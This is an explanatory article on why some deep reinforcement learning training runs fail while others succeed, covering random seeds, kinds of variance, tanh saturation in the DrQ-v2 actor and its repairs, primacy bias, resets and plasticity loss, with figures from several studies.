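# Failed Training Runs in Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Case for Worst-Case Performance

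## Training runs, random seeds and failed runs

Deep reinforcement learning is a way to train a neural network by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment such as a video game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward for what it does, and adjusts its network to collect more reward. Several parts of this process are random, so two training runs of the same agent on the same task rarely produce exactly the same result.

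Researchers usually report the outcome as a chart of learning curves, with the amount of training on the horizontal axis and the agent's score on the vertical axis. When each run has its own line, the charts for some tasks show most lines rising together and finishing close to one another, while a few stay flat along the bottom throughout. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger, 2021) includes such a chart for 40 runs of one agent that had to make a simulated body walk. Several runs had not improved by the halfway point, and most of those had not improved by the end either. Scores in the remaining runs varied fairly little.

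A training run is one complete training from scratch. All 40 runs used the same code, settings and task, but different random seeds. A random seed is a number that fixes the pseudo-random choices a program makes. A failed run is one that does not learn early and has not recovered when training ends. Some papers use the terms "outlier run" or "broken seed" for a failed run.

A more common kind of chart hides the pattern because it shows only the average of all runs with a shaded band around it. Suppose nine runs reach a score of 950 and one stays at 50. The average is 860, which no run scored. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tanaka and Mahmood, 2026) shows real cases in which no single run followed the average curve or the band.

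### How the agent learns, and from what

At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment answers with a reward and a new state. One attempt at the task, from its start until the game ends or the time runs out, is an episode, and the total reward the agent collects in an episode is the return. Inside the learning algorithm, later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones:

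G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state. Many agents for robot control, including the one that Bjorck and colleagues trained, use two networks. The actor is the policy: a state goes in and an action comes out. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then carries on with its policy. To train the critic, the algorithm compares this estimate with a target that contains one step of real experience:

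target = r + γQ̂(s′, a′)

In this formula, r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached, a′ is the action its policy picks there, and Q̂ is a second copy of the critic that changes more slowly. Each update reduces the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. The algorithm then adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate. Reward therefore affects the actor only through the critic, whose targets depend partly on its own earlier estimates.

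In a method called experience replay, the algorithm computes these updates from past experience stored in a replay buffer. Every step adds a record of the state, action, reward and next state, and the buffer keeps the most recent records, often a million of them. For each update, the algorithm draws a small random sample, called a minibatch, from the buffer (256 records in the experiments of Bjorck and colleagues).

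All of those records come from the agent's own behaviour, so a walking agent whose policy leaves it on the floor fills its buffer with records of lying on the floor. In supervised learning, by contrast, a network learns from a fixed collection of labelled examples, and a bad image classifier gets the same photographs as a good one. The quality of a reinforcement learning agent's data depends on what the agent learned before, as *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) notes. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone, 2018) calls the consequence a "cascading effect": a small difference in early experience between two runs leads to different policies, which gather different experience, and the runs drift further apart.

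An agent can recover from a bad start because the feedback between its behaviour and its data can also correct errors. If the critic overrates an action, the actor will try it, the reward will be lower than predicted, and the critic will lower its estimate. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) describes this as a self-correction mechanism that an agent loses when it trains only on data gathered by others. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) sets out an experiment for studying the difference, in which one agent acts and learns as usual while a second, with different starting weights, trains on exactly the same batches in the same order but never gathers its own data. So the feedback between behaviour and data explains why runs diverge, but not why most recover from a poor start and a few do not.

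### What a seed controls

A computer generates "random" numbers with a formula, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. *TANDEM* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, uses one seed for the network's starting weights, the sampling of actions and the order of minibatches, and a separate set of seeds to generate the worlds in which the agents train. Patterson and colleagues compare the two main sources of difference, the weights an agent starts with and the data it then encounters, to nature and nurture.

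Two runs can differ even when every seed is fixed. *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the official documentation for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch, warns that results may differ between software releases, between platforms, and between ordinary processors and graphics chips, even with identical seeds. This is partly because computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long addition depends slightly on the order of the terms, and parallel hardware does not always add them in the same order. Programmers can force a fixed order for many operations, but this often slows the program.

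Rounding errors sound too small to matter, but Nagarajan and colleagues measured their effect. They trained an agent on the Atari game Breakout five times with every seed fixed and the graphics chip free to vary. After 20 million steps the standard deviation of the five scores was 12.41% of their average. When they forced deterministic operations as well, the five learning curves coincided exactly. They then let one other source vary at a time:

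| What differed between the five runs | Spread of final scores (standard deviation as a share of the average) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Minibatch sampling | 6.69% |
| Rounding on the graphics chip | 12.41% |
| Exploratory random actions | 16.85% |
| Randomness in the game itself | 37.65% |
| Starting weights | 43.61% |

Five runs of one game are too few to trust the order of these rows, and Nagarajan and colleagues could not establish that starting weights matter more than exploration. A large spread across different starting weights also doesn't mean that some weights are bad, because any change, even a rounding error, changes the course of the run.

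The same program with the same seeds also gave a different learning curve on a second machine, so the phrase "broken seed" can be misleading. Seed 7 may fail on one computer and succeed on another, because a seed selects one of very many paths, and which one depends on everything else in the set-up. Large systems may not repeat exactly even when the seeds are known. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), on training language-model agents, gives its seeds but does not claim bit-for-bit repeatability for computations spread over many processors. Physical robots also have sensor delays, which no seed controls and which *A Survey on Reproducibility by Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) counts among the sources of randomness.

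Researchers can train an agent many times with different seeds and look at all the results, but many still train only a few times. *RLDISCOVER* (2026) reports three seeds per task, and on one robot-manipulation task only one of the three solved it. Three runs are enough to reveal failures that common but will usually miss rarer ones. In one simple test environment, Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of runs did very badly. At that rate, ten runs will all look fine about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a researcher who stops there will report that the agent is dependable.

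### Four things called variance

Researchers use "variance" for at least four different quantities, and a method that reduces one may not reduce the others. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three of them.

Run-to-run variation is the spread of results across independent training runs of the same agent on the same task. Failed runs are part of this variation and tend to split the results into two clusters, one near the starting score and one near the score of a trained agent. A standard deviation describes such a distribution poorly.

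Within a single run, the score also rises and falls from one test to the next during training. The Breakout experiment separates this variation from the variation between runs. Its five fully deterministic runs were identical, so there was no variation between them, but the curve they shared still changed sharply between consecutive tests.

A finished policy, whose weights no longer change, also scores differently from one trial to the next. Such a trial is a rollout. Chance in the environment is enough to make rollouts differ, and a researcher who tests each policy only a few times can mistake this for a difference between runs. Bjorck and colleagues split the two apart algebraically. Let μ be the true average return of the policy that a run produces, σ² the variance of that policy's return from episode to episode, and n the number of test episodes. The variance of a run's measured score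 is then

Var(μ) + E[σ²]/n

where E[σ²] is the average of σ² over runs. More test episodes shrink the second term and leave the first alone. In their experiments the second term was already small beside the first.

The choice of random seed sometimes makes a large difference. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn by imitating people, reports ten trials for each trained policy. For one type of model, policies trained with different seeds differed no more than would be expected by chance. For another, four policies trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different seeds failed to start moving in 8, 7, 4 and 0 of their ten trials, a spread that would be very unlikely by chance alone (p = 0.001).

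The last meaning is noise in gradient estimates. A gradient is the direction in which the algorithm shifts the network's weights, and each update estimates it with some error because it uses only a small sample of data. In papers, "variance reduction" often means reducing this error. The error is at most loosely linked to failed runs, because an agent whose gradient is always zero has no gradient noise but learns nothing.

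### Failed runs, collapses and the training budget

Low variation between runs is not good in itself, since an agent that performs badly in every run has almost none. A run counts as failed only if other runs of the same agent succeed.

A failed run also differs from a collapse, in which an agent learns something and then loses it. Chan and colleagues detect collapses using drawdown, a measure from economics defined here as the current score minus the highest score so far in the run. Drawdown is large and negative when a run collapses, but it remains close to zero when the score stays near the minimum throughout, so a failed run looks steady by this measure.

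The number of collapses counted can depend heavily on the threshold used to define one. In *Calibrated Partial Resets*, McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot on ground whose friction kept changing. They counted a collapse when the return fell at least 8,000 points below an earlier peak and stayed down for at least 4 million steps. Two of the methods they compared collapsed in more than 40% of runs when the threshold was 4,000 points, but in none when it was 10,000. This is partly because a method's return cannot fall 10,000 points if it never rose high enough.

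Whether a run counts as failed also depends on the length of training, which is arbitrary. When researchers write that a run "never recovers", they mean that it had not recovered when they stopped training. Bjorck and colleagues stopped after 1,000 episodes. Some of their walking agents scored very low for a long time, with little sign of progress, and then learned. These agents would have counted as failures if training had been half as long, and some of the agents that did fail might have learned if it had been ten times as long. A failure rate therefore applies to a particular agent, task and length of training, and comparing two rates means little if the lengths differ.

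An agent can be active even when its learning curve is flat. Patterson and colleagues trained agents to cross a small grid with a cliff along one edge. Some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately each time.

Researchers disagree about why some training runs fail and whether these failures can be prevented. Bjorck and colleagues blame a flaw in the network's design, which they say a few lines of code can fix. Others suspect that the network has lost its ability to learn from new data, or that the agent never encountered useful experience.

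They also disagree about whether failed runs matter much. A developer who trains in simulation can test the finished policy and discard a bad one, so a failed run wastes only computing time. Tanaka and Mahmood consider agents that learn while already in use. When one of these runs fails, the agent behaves badly in the real world before anyone has a finished policy to test.

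## The view that failed runs come from a removable fault in the network

Bjorck and colleagues trace at least some failed runs to the way the network produces its actions. If they are right, researchers can fix the network and most of the failures should stop. The alternative is that learning by trial and error is inherently risky, so anyone who uses it has to accept some failed runs.

### The agent and the five tasks

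The agent in these experiments is DrQ-v2, which learns to control simulated bodies from images alone. *Mastering Visual Continuous Control* (Yarats, Fergus and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. Each observation is a stack of three consecutive video frames, 84 pixels square, so that movement shows up as a difference between frames. An encoder network turns the stack into a list of numbers, called features, which the actor and the critic both use as input. During training, the algorithm shifts every image by up to four pixels in a random direction so that the encoder doesn't depend on exact pixel positions.

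DrQ-v2 has two critics, and its target contains three steps of real reward instead of one:

target = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³ min(Q̂₁, Q̂₂)

Critics tend to overestimate the value of actions, and the algorithm trains the actor to choose actions with high estimates, so the errors can compound. Taking the smaller of two estimates guards against this. The agent explores by adding random noise to the actor's output. The noise's standard deviation starts at 1.0, which is large for actions that range from −1 to 1, and falls to 0.1 over the first 500,000 steps.

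The tasks come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard collection of simulated bodies. An episode has 1,000 steps worth between 0 and 1 point each, so the highest possible return is 1,000. To find tasks on which runs differ a lot, Bjorck and colleagues ranked 21 tasks by the standard deviation divided by the mean in the published DrQ-v2 results. They used this ratio because high-scoring tasks tend to have large standard deviations. They chose five tasks from the top of the ranking, skipping an easier version of the finger task: turning an object with a finger (a ratio of 0.74), walking on two legs (0.48), hopping on one (0.36), swinging up a two-part pendulum called an acrobot (0.31) and reaching for a small target (0.22). They trained 40 new runs of the unmodified agent on each task, for one million frames per run.

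Picking tasks for their extreme results can mislead, because some will have looked extreme by luck. The new runs show little sign of this. The ratio rose on four of the five tasks and fell only slightly on the walking task, to 0.46.

### How many runs failed

The unmodified walking agents had a mean return of 769.1 and a standard deviation of 350.1. If we assume every run ends at one of two scores, good or bad, those two numbers are enough to estimate how many runs failed. This calculation is illustrative and does not come from the paper.

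Let p be the share of failed runs and d the gap between a good score and a bad one. Then

mean = good score − pd

variance = p(1−p)d²

A good walking run scores about 962, judging by the repaired agents described below, so pd = 962 − 769.1 = 192.9. The variance is 350.1², or about 122,570, and dividing it by (pd)² gives (1−p)/p ≈ 3.29, so p ≈ 0.23 and d ≈ 828. By this estimate, about 23% of the runs, or nine of the 40, failed, and they scored about 134 on average.

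The real runs were less tidy. A walker that learns nothing scores about 25. When Bjorck and colleagues raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to thirty times its usual value, ten runs averaged 25.5 with a standard deviation of 6.4. So 134 is too high for runs that learned nothing, and the late learners among the 40 runs probably explain the difference. Six runs at 25, four at 440 and thirty at 962 would also give a mean of 769 and a standard deviation of 349. Both cases fit the summary numbers, and in both a minority of runs produces nearly all the spread.

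### Explanations that the experiments count against

The most obvious possible cause is a bad start. Bjorck and colleagues tested this by training ten pairs of runs. The runs in each pair shared their starting weights and the experience gathered before learning begins, but differed in all later randomness. If a bad start makes a run fail, the other run in its pair should tend to do badly too. The correlation between the paired runs' scores fluctuated around zero throughout training. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about ±0.6, so a strong correlation is unlikely, but the experiment could have missed a moderate one.

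Another possibility is that the tasks are fragile, so that small differences between policies cause large differences in return. The test replaced an increasing share of trained policies' actions with random ones. Returns fell gradually on all five tasks, which makes it hard to blame the environment for a gap of 800 points between two walkers. However, the test only covers policies close to a good one, and the result may not hold for a policy that has never got the body upright.

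An agent that learns from images must learn to extract useful features from them, and some runs might fail because the encoder never does. Bjorck and colleagues tried giving the agent a pretrained encoder. They also tried self-supervised learning, which trains the encoder without reward: the algorithm takes two neighbouring frames, shifts each at random, and adjusts the encoder so that the features of one predict the features of the other. Results still varied widely between runs, and they concluded that learning visual features was not what limited the original agent.

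Agents in both good and bad runs earned some reward from the very beginning, because even a walker lying on the floor gets a few points. The failed agents therefore had information to learn from but did not use it.

### How an actor gets stuck

The simulated motors have limits, so every action must lie between −1 and 1. The actor's last layer can produce any number x, which the agent maps into this range by setting the action to a = tanh(x). The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and flattens further out. Its slope at x is 1 − tanh²(x).

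| Output of the last layer, x | Action, tanh(x) | Slope, 1 − tanh²(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.00018 |

The slope matters because the learning signal has to pass through it. To improve the actor, the algorithm works out how the critic's estimate Q would change with each weight w in the actor's network:

∂Q/∂w = ∂Q/∂a × (1 − tanh²(x)) × ∂x/∂w

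Suppose the critic has correctly learned that a smaller action would be better, so the first factor is large. At x = 5, the middle factor still cuts the signal to about one part in 5,500, an effect called saturation. Beyond about x = 9, the 32-bit arithmetic that most neural networks use rounds tanh(x) to exactly 1, so the computed slope is zero. Many training methods automatically enlarge small gradients, but they cannot enlarge a gradient of zero.

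Early in training the critic has learned very little, and its estimate may simply rise towards one end of the range. The algorithm then keeps increasing x to raise the estimate, and x can become very large because nothing in the standard objective limits it. In the failed walking runs, Bjorck and colleagues found almost no gradient reaching the actor and actions stuck near their limits, which prevents walking because the motors all push at full strength in fixed directions.

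However, the successful runs also seem to have saturated at first, and most of them escaped, so saturation alone cannot explain why one run fails and another does not. The paper does not establish what makes the difference, but the experiment with twins suggests that it depends on chance events after the start, such as which records the algorithm draws from its buffer.

A simplified calculation, again not from the paper, shows how one mechanism could produce normal runs, late learners and failures from modest differences in how far x overshoots. Suppose the critic has corrected itself and pushes x back towards zero with constant force c. For large x the slope of tanh is close to 4e^(−2x), so x shrinks at the rate 4ce^(−2x), and the time to return from a starting point x₀ is roughly e^(2x₀)/(8c). Every extra unit of x₀ multiplies that time by e², or about 7.4. If an actor at x = 3 needs 10,000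 frames to recover, one at x = 4 needs 74,000, one at x = 5 needs 546,000, and one at x = 6 needs four million, which is four times the length of these runs. Real training is messier, since the critic's push varies and the training method may enlarge small gradients.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL*, had earlier found a different problem with saturated actions in soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. Without that reward, the values going into tanh on a humanoid task with 17 action dimensions were mostly far outside the range from −10 to 10, whereas with it they stayed mostly between −1.5 and 1.5. On a walking task with six action dimensions, the values stayed small with or without the reward, so a missing safeguard doesn't always lead to saturation.

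In that experiment the harm came from lost exploration, because the agent added its random noise before tanh. At x = 5, noise of ±0.3 keeps the action between 0.9998 and 0.99995, so the agent repeats almost the same action. DrQ-v2 adds noise after tanh, where the same noise can lower an action of 1 to 0.7. A saturated DrQ-v2 agent therefore still tries different actions, and its critic can learn from the results, but the actor barely changes in response to what the critic has learned.

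### Ten attempted repairs

If saturation causes the failures, preventing it should prevent them. Bjorck and colleagues compared ten changes to the agent, running each ten times per task. The table gives averages over the five tasks, except for the last column, which gives the standard deviation for the walking task only. The baseline figures match those from the 40 original runs.

| Change to the agent | Mean return | Standard deviation | Standard deviation, walking |
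|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 404.8 | 181.0 | 350.1 |
| Penalty on large x | 468.4 | 100.3 | 15.4 |
| Penultimate normalization, actor only | 477.9 | 84.1 | 8.0 |
| Penultimate normalization, actor and critic | 568.2 | 92.3 | 7.0 |
| Layer normalization | 507.1 | 141.7 | 13.5 |
| Output normalization | 437.6 | 85.2 | 17.2 |
| Learning-rate warmup | 384.1 | 168.5 | 423.4 |
| Gradient clipping at 1 | 350.7 | 187.5 | 425.3 |
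| Gradient clipping at 10 | 326.0 | 196.6 | 426.3 |
| Spectral normalization | 279.1 | 105.2 | 128.0 |
| Smaller weights in the last layer | 278.5 | 199.3 | 444.0 |

The penalty is the most direct test of the explanation, because it discourages large values of x and changes nothing else. It adds a small term to the actor's loss that grows with the size of x. The gradient of this term reaches x without passing through tanh, so it still works when the critic's signal has vanished. With a penalty of λx² and λ = 10⁻⁶, for example, the gradient at x = 10 is 2 × 10⁻⁵, while the slope of tanh there is about 8 × 10⁻⁹. At small x the penalty is negligible. Bjorck and colleagues found that values of λ as low as 10⁻⁶ helped. On the walking task the mean rose from 769.1 to 956.3 and the standard deviation fell to 15.4, which is too small for any of the ten runs to have failed. This is good evidence that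 saturation caused the walking failures and did not merely accompany them.

Penultimate normalization works on the features that enter the network's last layer. Normally the last layer computes x = w·φ + b, where φ is the list of features, w the layer's weights and b a constant, and x can grow because either w or φ grows. The repair divides φ by its own length:

x = w·φ/‖φ‖ + b

Now the features always have length one, so |x| can never exceed ‖w‖ + |b|. Large features from the earlier layers can no longer push tanh into its flat region by themselves, and a single update to w cannot move x by more than the size of that update. The actor can still output extreme actions, but only if the last layer's weights grow. In the plotted walking runs that used this repair, actions grew quickly early in training without saturating.

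Applying the same repair to the critic raised the mean further, from 477.9 to 568.2, mostly through better results on the finger and reaching tasks. The critic's output does not pass through tanh, so preventing saturated actions can't be the only reason the repair helps. In ten new runs of each version of the agent on the reaching task, Bjorck and colleagues found that the critic's estimates rose steadily with normalization and often swung wildly without it. They suspect that the swings make it hard for the actor to learn, because the actions that look best keep changing. But the average standard deviation also rose, from 84.1 to 92.3, and the hopping agents did worse than with actor normalization alone.

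Layer normalization, a common technique, shifts and rescales a layer's features to a standard mean and spread. It also removed the walking failures, but the acrobot's mean return fell from 122.0 to 43.5, and results on the reaching task became more variable.

Wang and colleagues proposed output normalization as a remedy in SAC. When the values going into tanh, one for each action dimension, have an average size above 1, the method divides them all by that average. It worked well on four tasks but failed completely on the acrobot, which scored 13.3. The acrobot has only one motor, so the average is the size of its single value. The method therefore keeps that value between −1 and 1 and the action, apart from noise, between −0.76 and 0.76, so the agent can never choose full power. Bjorck and colleagues suspect that this kind of direct limit hurts the acrobot.

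The changes that did not help are also evidence about the cause. Gradient clipping shortens any update above a set size, so it might have prevented the early overshoot, but it cannot free a stuck actor, whose updates are already too small. Warmup keeps the learning rate low at first and then raises it. This should also have prevented overshoot if large first steps were to blame, but it did not. By the two-outcome calculation, about three of the ten walking runs failed with warmup, and about three with either form of clipping. Such results would often occur by chance if neither change had any effect. Starting with last-layer weights 100 times smaller than usual seems to have done harm, with about six failures in ten, so an actor that starts far from saturation can evidently still become saturated.

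Spectral normalization, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, reduced the average spread to 105.2, partly because it produced poor agents. The mean on the reaching task fell from 678.0 to 213.6.

Each change was tested in only ten runs. At a true failure rate of 23%, a change with no effect would still produce ten successful runs about 7% of the time (0.77¹⁰). But five different changes each brought the walking task's standard deviation below 20. If none of them had any effect, the chance of all fifty runs succeeding would be about 1 in 500,000.

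### The combined agent

Bjorck and colleagues then built an agent with penultimate normalization in both networks, the penalty on large x, and self-supervised learning for the first 10,000 steps. They trained it 40 times on each of the five tasks.

| Task | Baseline: mean (standard deviation) | Combined agent: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 122.0 (76.0) | 227.7 (59.0) |
| Finger turn | 278.6 (221.2) | 653.5 (183.1) |
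| Hopper | 176.2 (90.3) | 231.1 (40.8) |
| Reacher | 678.0 (167.3) | 893.4 (120.0) |
| Walker | 769.1 (350.1) | 964.2 (6.2) |
| Average | 404.8 (181.0) | 594.0 (81.8) |

The average standard deviation fell by more than half and the mean return rose by almost half. On the walking task, the variance (the standard deviation squared) fell by a factor of about 3,000. The two-outcome model predicts this if the repair fixes every failed run and leaves the good ones largely unchanged.

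But the walking task accounts for about 70% of the fall in the average standard deviation. Across the other four tasks, the average standard deviation fell by about a quarter, from 138.7 to 100.7. Those tasks improved mainly in their means, which suggests that the changes helped ordinary runs as well as failed ones. The claim that a few failed runs cause most of the spread, and that repairing the network removes them, fits walking much better than it fits turning an object with a finger.

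Part of the remaining spread may come from the test episodes rather than from training. On the reaching task, a trained policy's return varies greatly between episodes, partly because the target appears in different places. For the baseline agent, the variance between episodes was 176,212, so a score averaged over ten test episodes has a variance of 17,621 from this source alone, or a standard deviation of about 133. The combined agent's standard deviation was 120. There may therefore have been little variation between its runs left to remove, although its episodes may have varied less than the baseline's because it was a better agent.

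A test with higher learning rates also supports the view that the original network is unstable. Larger steps should make an unstable network fail more often, and they did. When Bjorck and colleagues tripled the learning rate, the baseline's mean score on the walking task dropped to 330.2 and its standard deviation rose to 415.3, which corresponds to seven failures in ten under the two-outcome model. At ten times the usual rate, no baseline run learned to walk. The combined agent scored 962.2 at three times the usual rate and 960.1 at thirty times. On the other four tasks, at ten times the usual rate, the baseline averaged 19.8 and the combined agent 427.6.

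### Sixteen more tasks

Repairs chosen by their results on five tasks may suit only those five. Bjorck and colleagues therefore ran the combined agent on all 21 tasks that Yarats and colleagues had classed as easy or medium, 16 of which had not been used in designing it. They used the same settings for every task and ten runs for each new one. Across the 21 tasks, the average standard deviation fell by more than half and the average return rose. On four of the new tasks (finger spin, hopper stand, walker run and walker stand), the variance fell by a factor of ten or more. The gains were greatest among the lowest-scoring runs.

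Performance got worse on two tasks, running with a simulated cheetah and walking on four legs. When Bjorck and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold on these tasks, the combined agent improved markedly, so its updates had probably been too small. Normalization changes how far the network's output moves for a given learning rate, so a rate that suits the original network may not suit the repaired one. The repair takes only a few lines of code, but someone who adds it to a working agent may have to search for good settings again.

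### When rewards are rare

Four of the five tasks on which the combined agent still varied most have sparse rewards, meaning that nearly every step gives no reward until the agent happens to do the right thing. On these tasks, Bjorck and colleagues found a different fault, in the rule that takes the smaller of the two critics' estimates.

Suppose the first critic predicts zero everywhere, which is nearly correct while the agent has found almost no reward. The second critic has begun to learn from a rare success and predicts a positive value. The target uses the smaller prediction, so it is zero wherever the real reward is zero, and training pulls the second critic back down. In ten runs on a pendulum swing-up task, almost all the targets often stayed at zero.

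The remedy is to use the average of the two estimates in the critics' target and keep the smaller one when training the actor. Bjorck and colleagues call this asymmetrically clipped double Q-learning. On the four sparse tasks, it raised the mean return from 689.7 to 787.8 and lowered the standard deviation from 248.2 to 143.2. The mean fell to 505.4 when the average was also used for the actor, and to 487.9 when it was used only for the actor. Using the smaller estimate to guard against overrated actions therefore still seems necessary when training the actor.

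Averaging alone did not help with the pendulum. The mean barely changed, and the standard deviation rose from 283.5 to 318.6. Continuing self-supervised learning throughout training was not enough alone either. It lowered the mean from 641.8 to 235.0 on a sparse-reward task that involves balancing a pole on a cart. Together the two changes worked well on both tasks, with means of 828.0 and 802.5 and standard deviations of 24.2 and 29.4. Such interactions are hard to predict, and with ten runs per combination, some of the differences may be due to chance. Postponing training until the agent had seen its first reward, a third idea, made no clear difference.

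With averaging and longer self-supervised learning added, the agent's average standard deviation over the 21 tasks was less than a third of the baseline's. This supports the claim that much of the variance is removable, but it weakens any explanation based on tanh alone. Stuck actors, swinging critics and targets full of zeros are separate faults, and a researcher may discover one only after repairing another.

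### One agent and one family of tasks

Bjorck and colleagues present their work as a case study. They tested one agent, which uses tanh to produce its actions, on one collection of simulated tasks. An agent that plays Atari games picks from a short list of buttons without using tanh, so it cannot fail in exactly this way. The researchers also left most settings fixed, although settings can affect variance too. They expect the best repair to depend on the algorithm. They hope steadier training will make reinforcement learning easier to use in sensitive real-world applications, but they did not test it in any.

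Later work supports the suspicion that DrQ-v2's network is unusually unstable. In *V-Simba*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) used SAC to train that network and their own new design to make a simulated dog stand up. Over five runs, many units in the DrQ-v2 network became inactive, which researchers often take as a sign that a network is losing its ability to learn. Its features were also less diverse than the new network's, and small changes to its weights could change its error sharply. The new network, which normalizes its features at many points and keeps its weights small, showed none of these problems to the same degree. It also outperformed DrQ-v2 across three collections of tasks. Kim and colleagues did not count failed runs, and they treat their measurements as diagnostic signs that do not directly predict an agent's score.

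Their analysis also identifies a cost of normalization. If a layer's output is always rescaled, multiplying its weights by a constant c leaves the result unchanged:

Norm(cWx) = Norm(Wx)

Here W stands for the weights and x for the layer's input. Multiplying the weights by c makes the gradient c times smaller, so a normalized layer learns more and more slowly as its weights grow during training, unless something limits their growth. Kim and colleagues penalize large weights for this reason. Penultimate normalization protects the actor from one way of losing its learning signal, but over a long enough run it could weaken the signal to the layers beneath it as their weights grow.

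Tanaka and Mahmood tried penultimate normalization on two other algorithms, with 100 runs per task. It narrowed the variation in one, but in SAC it mostly left the variation unchanged or widened it.

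## The view that failed runs come from a lost ability or opportunity to learn

Saturated actions may not be the only reason failed runs don't recover, and other researchers have looked for the cause in how an agent learns from its own experience. Its networks might no longer be able to learn from good data, or its data might no longer contain anything useful.

### Overfitting to the first data

An agent with a replay buffer trains repeatedly on its earliest records because at first it has no others. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this can do lasting damage. They define "primacy bias" as a tendency to overfit early experience, fitting a small set of records so closely that later learning suffers. The fault is then harder to correct because the agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from next.

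Nikishin and colleagues deliberately exaggerated the problem in their main experiment. They trained SAC agents to make a simulated four-legged body run. The ordinary agent updated its networks once per step. Another agent collected 100 records, updated its networks 100,000 times on those records alone, and then trained normally. They call this treatment heavy priming. The primed agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps.

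Bad data alone might explain that result, so they tested the data separately. When SAC with nine updates per step did poorly on the same task, they gave its replay buffer to a new agent with the same settings and fresh weights. Over ten runs, the new agent's returns rose quickly towards the best possible level. The failing agents had collected experience good enough to learn from, so the fault was in their networks.

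The remedy is to periodically reset some or all of the network's layers to new random weights while keeping the replay buffer. Nikishin and colleagues reset everything every 200,000 steps for SAC, and the last three of seven layers for DrQ, the predecessor of DrQ-v2. Performance drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. Across tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task, resets raised the interquartile mean (the average of the middle half of the results) from 501 to 656 for SAC and from 569 to 762 for DrQ. This average leaves out the lowest quarter of results, so resets must have helped many ordinary runs as well as any failed ones.

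Resets help most when the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, is high. At a replay ratio of 32, resets more than doubled SAC's performance. They did not help the simulated cheetah, which learned reliably without them.

Two of the DrQ runs look much like failed runs. On a pole-balancing task with sparse rewards, the critic never learned anything useful, although the agent reached its goal in about 2% of episodes. On a two-legged standing task, the critic's estimates became far too large and stayed that way for hundreds of thousands of steps. Both agents scored close to zero without resets but learned almost perfect policies with them. Nikishin and colleagues say such patterns occur often but do not give a failure rate.

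However, a successful reset is weak evidence about why a run failed. New weights remove overfitting, but they also free a saturated actor, revive inactive neurons and erase inflated value estimates.

### A critic that stops learning

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. In *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2023) studied which part of the DrQ-v2 agent loses plasticity, and when. DrQ-v2 is the agent whose failed runs Bjorck and colleagues examined.

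They measured it with the fraction of active units:

FAU = (number of units with output above zero) / (total number of units)

Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. While a unit outputs zero, no learning signal passes through it, so a network with few active units has less capacity to change. Counting active units measures this capacity only indirectly, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work found the measure limited for the convolutional layers that process images.

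One experiment compared DrQ-v2 with and without data augmentation, which randomly shifts images during training. The encoder and the actor had similar fractions of active units with or without it. Early in training, augmentation restored the critic's fraction almost to that of a new network, and returns were much higher. Augmentation also helped when the agent used a fixed encoder trained on photographs, so its benefit does not come mainly from better visual features.

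A technique called plasticity injection gave a more direct test. Suppose h is the part of a network that turns features z into an output. The researcher freezes h and adds two new networks with identical random weights:

output = h(z) + h₁(z) − h₂(z)

At first h₁ and h₂ cancel, so the agent behaves exactly as before. After that, only h₁ trains, which gives the agent a fresh network for learning without erasing what it knows. This makes the result easier to interpret than the result of a reset. When Ma and colleagues left augmentation off for the first million steps of a two-legged running task, injection into the critic improved performance markedly. When they used augmentation throughout, injection into either the actor or the critic did not change performance.

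The timing of augmentation also mattered. Switching it off after the critic had recovered did no harm, but switching it on late could not rescue an agent that had trained without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the cause is the critic's early targets, which are based on few records and poor estimates and change quickly as the estimates change. A critic that loses its plasticity fitting these targets cannot learn from the better data that come later. If they are right, an early failure can last even though the environment still provides useful experience.

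The replay ratio affects how much plasticity the critic loses. DrQ-v2 normally makes one update every two steps, a ratio of 0.5. The table gives mean returns over five runs from experiments by Ma and colleagues. They also tried ReDo, which gives new weights only to inactive neurons.

| Task | Updates per step | Unmodified | Resets | ReDo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 0.5 | 828 | 799 | 788 |
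| Walker run | 0.5 | 710 | 648 | 618 |
| Quadruped run | 0.5 | 579 | 593 | 371 |
| Cheetah run | 2 | 793 | 885 | 873 |
| Walker run | 2 | 709 | 749 | 734 |
| Quadruped run | 2 | 417 | 511 | 608 |

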